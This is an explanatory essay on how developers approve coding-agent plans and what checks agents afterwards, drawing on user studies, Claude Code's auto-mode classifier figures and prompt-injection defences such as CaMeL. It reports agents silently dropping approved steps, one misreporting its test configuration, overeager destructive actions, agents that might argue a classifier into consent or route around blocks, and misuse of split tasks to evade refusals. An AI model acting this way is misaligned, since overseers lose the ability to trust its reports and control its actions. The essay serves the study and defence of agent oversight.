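The user's incentives don't come from the agent's training, and the user gains nothing from a plan that looks safer than it is. If training has taught a model to omit alarming steps, the user still wants to know about them. This independence is probably the most valuable thing that approval adds to an agent working alone. But the user's interests may differ from those of other people the plan affects. The developer approving the plan wants the login records moved this afternoon, but another team has to deal with the fraud report if it breaks.

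Most of the user's information comes from the agent that wrote the plan, which decides where to search, which results matter and which reasons to give for each step. Some users add information of their own. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some told the agent which of several approaches to take, or wrote the crucial code themselves when the plan repeatedly failed to address the problem. They also questioned the agent about its choices. A developer who supplies a fact the agent lacked is acting as an independent source, but one who only asks the agent to explain itself still depends on what the agent found.

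It is harder to say how independent the user's errors are of the agent's. People and language models reason differently, so they might make different mistakes, but the user looks for faults in the agent's plan instead of working out a separate plan to compare with it. This draws their attention to what the plan covers. The five steps for the login records, for example, prompt questions about columns, row counts and tests. A developer planning the job alone might have asked around before deleting a table, but could overlook that check when reviewing the agent's plan and approve the deletion in step 5 because it looks like the natural end of the list.

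### How developers read plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners before their experiment and found that six skimmed plans, limited their time on them, or passed through the review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most one page before accepting. Five of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. One estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another said that agents' repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

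Light review is sometimes sensible. The practitioners put more effort into planning large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components, and often sent small changes straight to the agent. If a change affects only code, a developer may learn more from the code than from the plan, and can discard the code if it is wrong. This doesn't work for step 5, which deletes the table before the developer can inspect the result.

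The practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, and paid less attention to whether its proposal would work. Two of them found plans for unfamiliar code especially hard to check. Users can independently judge whether the agent understood them, because nobody knows better than they do what they asked for. But the login plan would pass this check, since the agent understood that the developer wanted the records moved.

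A plan can also influence the user's later review of the code. Five of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done, and judged the output partly by how good the plan seemed. Participants rarely watched agents work. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. These developers do not review the plan and the code separately, so a mistaken belief formed while reading the plan can carry over into the code review. Both sets of interviews are small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews do not establish how common these habits are.

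### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a Visual Studio Code extension, to direct a reviewer's limited attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. A Waypoint plan lists what the agent inspected and what it could not reach. It labels each important assumption with its basis, which can be evidence in the project, a named outside source, a check the agent will run later, or only the agent's own assertion. An assumption without evidence from the project must link to a later check or include the consequence if it is false.

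The plan also gives the reasons for major decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with acceptance criteria that the agent can test or a person must judge. Most coding detail stays hidden until the reviewer opens it. The reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion, then send all the changes back to the agent together.

A Waypoint plan for the login records might show that the agent had no evidence about programs outside the project. That would give even a developer who had never heard of the fraud report a reason to ask colleagues. But the agent writes the list of assumptions. Although Waypoint instructs it to check its finished draft for unstated assumptions, it could miss one that it also missed while writing.

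To test Waypoint, Felder and colleagues asked sixteen developers to plan two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature let users recover deleted bookmarks, and the other let them arrange bookmarks by hand. Each participant used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other, and the researchers varied the order. Participants stopped once they had accepted a plan, and coding agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help.

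| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Rounds of revision that participants started | 21 | 21 |
| Separate requests, questions and endorsements | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the software's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
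| Average willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Reviewers' commitments that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

The times include both the participant's reading and the agent's work on revisions. Waypoint took longer even though participants started the same number of revision rounds. Users are most likely to add something the planner didn't have when they make requests about tests and required behaviour. These made up 42% of requests with Waypoint and 24% in ordinary plan mode. But seven of the 32 sessions contained no request or comment that the researchers could code.

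### More confidence, but not clearly more understanding

Participants were significantly more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, and felt better able to judge its assumptions. Fourteen of the sixteen said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes. But the two tools did not differ significantly in participants' scores on a short comprehension quiz taken from memory, or in their ratings of how well they could explain the plan to a colleague.

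If confidence rises and understanding doesn't, a better-looking plan could lead users to approve more mistakes. But the quiz is weak evidence that understanding didn't improve. It had only three questions, two of them about the structure of the codebase, and a sample of sixteen could easily miss a real improvement. In a direct comparison of the tools, 15 of the 16 participants said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

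Felder and colleagues argue that users may not need to understand a whole codebase to authorise a plan, as long as they can judge its scope, assumptions and evidence. This seems right, but the experiment did not directly measure how well users can judge these things. The researchers planted no false assumptions in the plans, so the results don't show whether Waypoint users would catch more of them.

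A user can judge a plan well and improve it without the agent carrying out the improvement. The commitments in the last row of the table are actionable requests that participants added during review and that entered the accepted plan. In ordinary plan mode, the agent failed to carry out seven of the 18. Six of the seven concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small increments. For example, one participant had asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original ticket, but the agent never did.

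The researchers' software tests did not reveal these failures. All 32 implementations passed, and so did 16 that agents produced without a plan. One implementation from ordinary plan mode passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

The better follow-through can't be credited to closer review alone, because Waypoint also changed how the agent wrote the plan and how it worked after approval, when it had to record evidence for each criterion it could check. The two groups of commitments also differed in size and kind, and all of them came from 13 people. The study covered two features of one application, and fourteen of the sixteen participants had no more than five years' experience. Waypoint's designers also coded the results. A senior developer on a familiar project would have more knowledge that the agent lacked, so the study may understate how much some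 users can contribute.

### Trust in plausible plans

An earlier experiment did compare people's reactions to sound and flawed plans. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked 248 people to use an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The assistant's initial plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the rest. Some participants could edit the plan. Separately, some could correct each action during execution. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

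He et al. called a person's trust calibrated if they trusted a plan with the highest quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. Between 75% and 97% of each group had calibrated trust on the tasks with correct initial plans, compared with 3% to 27% on the tasks with flawed ones. The average over all six tasks was about 50%. Someone who trusted every unedited plan without reading it would also score 50%, because three of the initial plans were correct and three were flawed.

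Letting people edit the plan did not improve this average. In one task, the assistant had to buy euros and sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions into a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. Nobody who had to accept the plan as written got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing also lowered the average rating of a plan for setting alarms, from the top score of 5 to 4.3 in one group of editors and 4.8 in the other.

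A likely explanation is that the flawed plans looked good. They were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required, and some participants praised plans in general as trustworthy. If polish hides a flaw, the user's chance of missing it depends on how the planner wrote the plan, so the user's errors are no longer fully independent of the planner's.

These percentages should not be applied to coding agents. The participants were online crowd workers handling invented errands, and the rule about one action per step was specific to that system, although a tutorial had explained it. Current models also write far better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so their plans should have fewer flaws, but the remaining flaws could be just as hard to see.

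Participants did better when they could see and correct specific actions. In a travel task, the plan was sound, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of participants who could correct actions got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Manual approval in Claude Code might also help when an agent departs from a good plan, but less when the plan is flawed, as with the login records.

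### What approval and rejection rates measure

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a tool that the software company Atlassian gave to its own engineers. HULA used GPT-4 to write a plan for a task, let the engineer edit it, and wrote code once the engineer approved. It produced plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of them (82%). The researchers counted anyone who didn't continue to the next step as having dropped out, so the other 18% may include engineers who stopped using the tool without rejecting the plan.

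Approval at Atlassian does not seem to have meant strong agreement. In a survey of 109 HULA users, 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task description. That figure is a share of users and the approval rate is a share of tasks, so the two don't conflict. Approving a plan was an easy way for an engineer to see what code it would lead to. HULA produced code for 376 tasks, and engineers submitted the code for colleagues to review in only 95 of them, so most of the filtering happened after the code was written. Filtering at that stage is reasonable when unwanted code can be discarded, but it gives no protection against a step that does damage during execution.

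Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic cites the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely than individual commands. Given the size of the gap, this is probably true to some extent. However, the announcement does not define a rejection or state how many plans were counted, over what period, or why users rejected them.

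The rate at which users reject plans depends heavily on what counts as a rejection. In Claude Code, "No, keep planning" is the standard way to ask for any change to the plan, whether the user wants a backup of the database or a shorter summary. In the sixteen sessions with ordinary plan mode that Felder and colleagues recorded, agents submitted 39 versions of plans. Participants started 21 rounds of revision, but the researchers recorded only three interventions as plan rejections, and every session ended with an accepted plan. The rejection rate could be 54% if it counts requests for revision, 8% if it counts explicit rejections, or zero if it counts only plans that never won approval.

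Even a clear count of rejections would not show how well users judge plans, because it does not separate rejections of flawed plans from rejections of sound ones. The next table assumes that one plan in five has a serious flaw, and all three of its hypothetical reviewers reject 39% of plans.

| Reviewer | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | All plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually spots serious flaws | 95% | 25% | 39% |
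| Cannot tell flawed plans from sound ones | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Tends to trust polished but flawed plans | 15% | 45% | 39% |

Anthropic's figure is good evidence that many users don't simply press "yes" when a plan appears. To find out which of these reviewers the users resemble, a researcher would need to know which plans were flawed.

### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic tested whether people catch known dangers, using single commands instead of plans. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

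Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers also became less careful as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In this test, the human check was weak and added little to the classifier. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as likely to catch these as any other dangerous command. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier stopped alone.

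The result is striking, but it comes from the company that sells Claude Code, which published it when announcing that it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them. They also judged one command among many, whereas users usually see a plan once or a few times per job and are asked to consider the work as a whole. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many dangerous plans users catch.

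The decline over a session may be more relevant to plan approval, because someone who approves several plans a day could also start to do it by habit. Some evidence suggests a similar change over months in the review of finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth.

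Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and accept that the agents' work may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved. The fall in comments makes it plausible that habit also contributed. Users could likewise come to approve plans out of habit if the plans usually turn out well.

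Careless plan approval matters more when few permission prompts follow it. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass permissions mode. In such a session, the standard "yes" to a plan may be the last decision the user makes before the agent finishes the work.

### One proposal or several

The experiments and product figures above cover only people who judge a single proposal without seeing alternatives. Open agency would let them choose among several proposals.

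A second plan gives the user information as well as a choice. With only one plan, deleting `logins` in step 5 looks like routine tidying, and the developer has to notice unprompted that it was a choice. If a second plan keeps the table for a month, the developer has to ask why the plans differ, and the answer could lead to the fraud report even if neither plan mentions it.

The benefit depends on how much the plans differ. If each plan has an 80% chance of deleting the table immediately, a single plan has a 20% chance of avoiding that. The chance that at least one of three plans avoids it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, if the plans are independent, but still 20% if they always agree. Three plans from the same conversation would probably be closer to 20%, because they would start from the same narrow search.

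Waypoint's list of rejected alternatives gives the user part of this benefit within a single plan, but the planner decides which alternatives to include and how to describe them, and it may unintentionally describe a rejected option poorly. A developer could instead ask a second agent to plan the job from the original request before showing it the first plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found from public Reddit discussions that some developers already delegate supervisory work to other agents. For the login records, a second planner would be most useful if it could also search the company's other projects.

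At the Waypoint sessions' average of 18 minutes per plan, reading three plans would take almost an hour, and a user who skims one plan is unlikely to study three. The harness could reduce the work by showing only where the plans differ. The developer might then skip the columns of the new table, which all three plans handle alike, and go straight to what happens to the old one. But if all three plans delete `logins`, the comparison would leave out the deletion, and the developer would again have to know about the fraud report or think to ask.

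## What checks the agent after approval, and what do stricter designs add?

If the developer misses the problem and approves all five steps, open agency still has two defences. The work proceeds in small steps with limited stakes, and a separate overseer watches it. How much of this protection a coding agent offers depends mostly on which approval option the developer chose.

### What approval authorises

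Approval switches on a permission mode that covers whole kinds of action, whether or not the plan mentions them. If the first answer switches the session to bypass permissions, even the classifier no longer applies. Anthropic lists a few actions that still need the user's consent in that mode, such as deleting the whole home folder or using a tool the user has marked "always ask", but deleting a database table isn't one of them.

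The new permission mode also outlasts the plan. The session normally stays in that mode until the developer changes it, so a request typed an hour later, without a plan, starts with the same permissions. A developer who used manual mode before planning can end up in auto mode this way. None of the answers to the approval prompt sets a deadline or a budget.

A developer who wants firmer limits has to write separate permission rules. A "deny" rule blocks matching commands in every mode, and an "ask" rule forces a prompt before the classifier is involved. In the shop, the developer could add an "ask" rule for the program that sends commands to the database. The agent would then edit code freely but stop before each database command, including the one that deletes `logins`. This is close to Drexler's idea of keeping the stakes of each unreviewed action low, but it depends on the developer thinking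 to add the rule.

### A second model that reviews actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier in March as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks. It does part of the job Drexler gives to overseers. In auto mode, the harness deals with each request in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. It sets aside "allow" rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
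2. It lets through actions that only read, and most edits to files in the working directory.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the harness tells the agent, which looks for another way to proceed.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's prose and tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might use its prose to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It adds that hostile text from files and web pages enters a session through tool results, so removing them makes the classifier harder to manipulate.

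Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

This makes the classifier more independent of the planner than a reviewer in the same conversation would be, because it never receives the agent's argument for treating `logins` as unused. But it also misses useful evidence, such as any tool result showing that the copied rows don't match the originals.

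The classifier usually runs on a different model from the agent. It uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, even when the user has chosen another model for the work. In a session on Opus 5.5, the two models differ but come from the same company, so their errors may still overlap. Sessions on Sonnet 4.6 are an exception and use Sonnet 4.6 for both the agent and the classifier.

### What the classifier judges actions against

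Anthropic designed the classifier for four causes of dangerous actions. An agent may be overeager and take a step to finish the job that the user wouldn't have approved. It may make an honest mistake about what an action affects, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said it wasn't seeing the last of these in practice at the time. It tuned the classifier to the first two, using examples from its own staff's sessions. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

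Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out the rules' order of precedence. Some rules always block, including the built-in one against sending private data outside the organisation. Others block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user has asked for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting the repo's shared history, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" does not.

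These published rules don't mention an approved plan, either as a limit on the agent or as evidence of what the user agreed to. The classifier might never read the plan, because the agent wrote it and the harness removes the agent's prose. The plan could still reach the classifier inside a tool call, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does.

This matters for step 5 because the developer never typed an instruction to delete `logins`. They typed a request to move the login records and then chose "yes" from a menu. By default, the classifier blocks production database migrations and the deletion of stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name. If it relies on what the developer typed, it will probably stop step 5 and protect the fraud report.

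If the overseer treats approval of the plan as consent to every step, it will probably let the deletion through. Approval would then have weakened a check that might have caught the mistake. Open agency needs oversight that enforces the plan, to catch departures from a good one, but it also needs oversight that judges each action independently of the plan, which can catch a dangerous step in a bad one.

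The classifier does little to check whether the agent follows the approved plan. If the agent skips a planned test or changes an unrelated file in the project, the classifier may have nothing to review. The Waypoint study found that agents do drop parts of accepted plans, and a check for dangerous actions won't detect those omissions.

A restriction that the developer types in the chat can bind the agent more firmly than the same restriction in the plan. If the developer writes "keep the old table until Friday", the classifier should block the agent from deleting the table until the developer lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that Friday has come. But the classifier rereads the conversation for such restrictions at each check, so compaction can remove them. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

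A blocked action doesn't reopen the plan either. If step 5 is blocked, the agent might rename the table instead, which would still break the fraud report, although the developer could quickly undo the rename. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness starts prompting the user for permission again.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same material again with written reasoning. Anthropic's figures from the launch show what each stage contributes:

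| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' work | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The remaining needless blocks add up over a long job. At a rate of 0.4% per call, an agent that makes 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one needless block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55), assuming errors are independent. The agent usually only has to retry after each one.

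The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 cases. If the classifier missed nine of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something in the session as consent when it didn't cover the action. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to rewrite shared history. It could easily make the same mistake with a "yes" to a five-step plan.

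Anthropic also warned at the launch that the classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks enough information about the user's environment. The fraud report is an example of such missing information. An organisation can describe its systems to the classifier in ordinary prose. An entry saying that other teams' programs read the customer database would help in every later session, but someone has to know this and write it down first.

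### Later tests of auto mode

The figures Anthropic published in August 2026 are more favourable. The classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did, and did well in three other comparisons. None of these comparisons repeats the test on the 52 overeager actions, so they don't show whether the 17% has fallen.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, partly by giving it more information about the project, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

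Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is the closest evidence to the login example, but users chose their own modes, and if they chose manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both modes' checks were equally good.

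In the third comparison, Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

### Returning decisions to the user

Blocking dangerous actions doesn't cover choices that are safe but still belong to the user. For example, a rule against destructive commands won't make the agent ask whether to keep duplicate rows from `logins`. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied how well a model can pick out such decisions and show the user the evidence for them.

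The three tests had 100 examples each. In the first, the model was given a project's specification with some requirements deleted and asked which important behaviour in the code it no longer covered. In the second, five documented behaviours in a program were changed in ways that its existing tests didn't detect. The third used records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model had to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation and point to the evidence.

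Sun and colleagues also built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a tool that arranges a long session for the reviewing model. It groups each demand with the agent's actions and response, then groups these sets by task, with references back to the original record. Ordinary software builds the graph without a language model, so no model's judgement affects the arrangement.

In the test with real sessions, all eight models pointed to the right evidence more often with the graph than with the raw record. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, improved from 55% to 61%. But the best score for naming the right decision was only 0.52 out of 1, even though the models were told that every session contained one.

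Longer sessions were harder. With the raw record, three models found the right evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. In all the failures that Sun and colleagues examined in these three models with the graph, the model had the relevant events but failed to identify their significance.

False alarms are a serious problem for any tool that interrupts people. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions with a decision the user should hear about and 50 without one. The last column below assumes that one session in ten contains such a decision. In each cell, the first figure is for the raw record and the second is for the graph.

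| Reviewing model | Sessions correctly flagged | Other sessions flagged by mistake | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% | 10% → 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% | 12% → 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% | 12% → 27% |

Luna flags nearly everything, so users would soon learn to ignore it. GLM-5.3 with the graph is much more selective, but under this assumption almost three in four of its flags would still be wrong, and it would miss nearly half of the decisions that matter.

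### When the review asks for clarification

Sun and colleagues then connected the graph to Codex. After the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out, the harness prompts it to check whether the plan or the request leaves an important choice open. If so, the agent must ask the user before starting any work that depends on the answer. Later, the harness can require the agent to check whether it changed the planned method and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. After ten tool calls or five minutes of work, the agent must check its results before reporting them.

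In one trial, the plan asked for the best settings for a classifier but didn't say whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. One setting had 70% accuracy and full recall, and another had 80% accuracy but only 33% recall. Without the review, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the review, it first asked the user, who also chose accuracy, so the result was the same.

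In another trial, Codex was comparing a new search method with saved results when part of its software failed. It switched to a backup that generated random numbers differently, which made the comparison unfair. Without the review, Codex reported using the same configuration, but with it, Codex found and corrected the difference, reran the comparison and told the user.

The review revealed the problem in all five published trials, but this is weak evidence. Sun and colleagues adapted the tasks from known failures and ran each only once with the review and once without. The agent also reviewed its own work, so a blind spot in its weights could go undetected in every check.

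For the login records, a reviewer checking the plan before execution might well ask what to do with duplicate rows, because the plan doesn't say. The reviewer would be less likely to ask about deleting `logins`, because step 5 clearly says to do it. But a clear instruction can still rest on a false assumption, and asking only about choices the plan leaves open won't reveal it.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

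A stricter approach limits how anything the agent reads can affect the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

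One of the six patterns, plan-then-execute, looks a lot like plan mode. The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness then allows only those calls. A hostile web page can't add a step that emails customer records to a stranger, but it may still affect the content of a permitted step, such as the wording of an email already in the plan.

Plan mode works in the opposite order. The agent reads project files, and perhaps web pages, before it writes the plan, so hostile text can influence the plan before the user approves it. The harness also doesn't restrict execution to the listed steps. Planning before reading would be awkward for most coding work, because an agent can hardly plan a change to code it hasn't read. A team could trust its own code and restrict only outside material, but outside packages and documentation are a large part of many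 projects.

CaMeL, from Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, gives stronger protection. It builds on a proposal by Willison to keep the model that can use tools away from untrusted text. Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to send a report on failed sign-ins to the contact named in a support ticket. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

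1. A planning model reads only the developer's request and writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the address, prepares the report and sends it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns the address in a fixed format.
4. The software records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. The address came from the ticket, and the report came from customer records.
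5. Before sending anything, the software checks these records against a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow customer data to go to an address taken from a ticket, the software refuses or asks the developer.

An attacker who writes the ticket can supply a false address, but can't rewrite the program or bypass the check. CaMeL therefore protects the content of a step as well as the list of steps, but only where the policy covers the data involved.

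On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks for testing attacks on agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some of the difficulty comes from the separation itself, because the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. It can't plan properly for a request such as "do whatever the ticket asks", because the right plan depends on text it isn't allowed to read. Someone also has to write the policies, and if these prompt the user too often, people may start approving actions out of habit.

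### One model can fill both roles

CaMeL's guarantee holds even when the same model writes the program and reads the ticket, because the protection comes from limiting what each copy can see and do. Even if the copy that reads the ticket is completely fooled by the attack, it can only return a value, and ordinary software decides where that value may go. This supports Drexler's view that separate roles don't require separate models, at least where software can enforce the boundary.

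However, the guarantee covers hostile input, not a planner that makes mistakes or has bad aims. CaMeL trusts the program that the planning model writes, so if that program included a step to delete `logins`, the software would carry it out unless a policy prohibited it. A policy such as "never delete a customer table without asking" would stop both careless and malicious planners, but only because someone had foreseen that harm. Separating the planner from untrusted text would not have prevented the mistake in the login plan, because no hostile text caused it.

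### When dividing the work makes it less safe

Separation can also remove information that a model needs to refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a person could get harmful results by dividing a task between models. A capable model that would have refused the whole request handled the difficult parts that looked harmless, and a weaker model did the rest. Each model could behave acceptably on the part it saw. The person in this case intended harm, but an honest planner could also split a job in a way that hides a danger.

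*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with groups of agents more directly, across 12 tasks. The tasks are set in a consultancy that solves business problems and a team that develops software. The groups' solutions served the business goal better than a single agent's but were less aligned with ethical expectations, even though the individual models were aligned. A likely explanation is that each agent concentrates on its assignment and assumes that another has considered the wider effects.

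This is evidence against the idea that adding roles automatically makes a system safer. It is weaker evidence against open agency, which also calls for competing plans, critics who can expose faults, and people who make the decisions. A group of agents that share one business goal may have none of these. A developer who replaces a single coding agent with a planner and several workers risks dividing the labour without adding independent judgement.

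Claude Code's checks on subagents address part of this problem. Inside a subagent, the main agent's assignment takes the place of a user's message, so a task the user never wanted can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, while the user's request is still available for comparison. It also reviews each action the subagent takes and, at the end, the whole record of its work. If the final review finds a problem, the harness adds a warning to the subagent's report, but the actions have already run.
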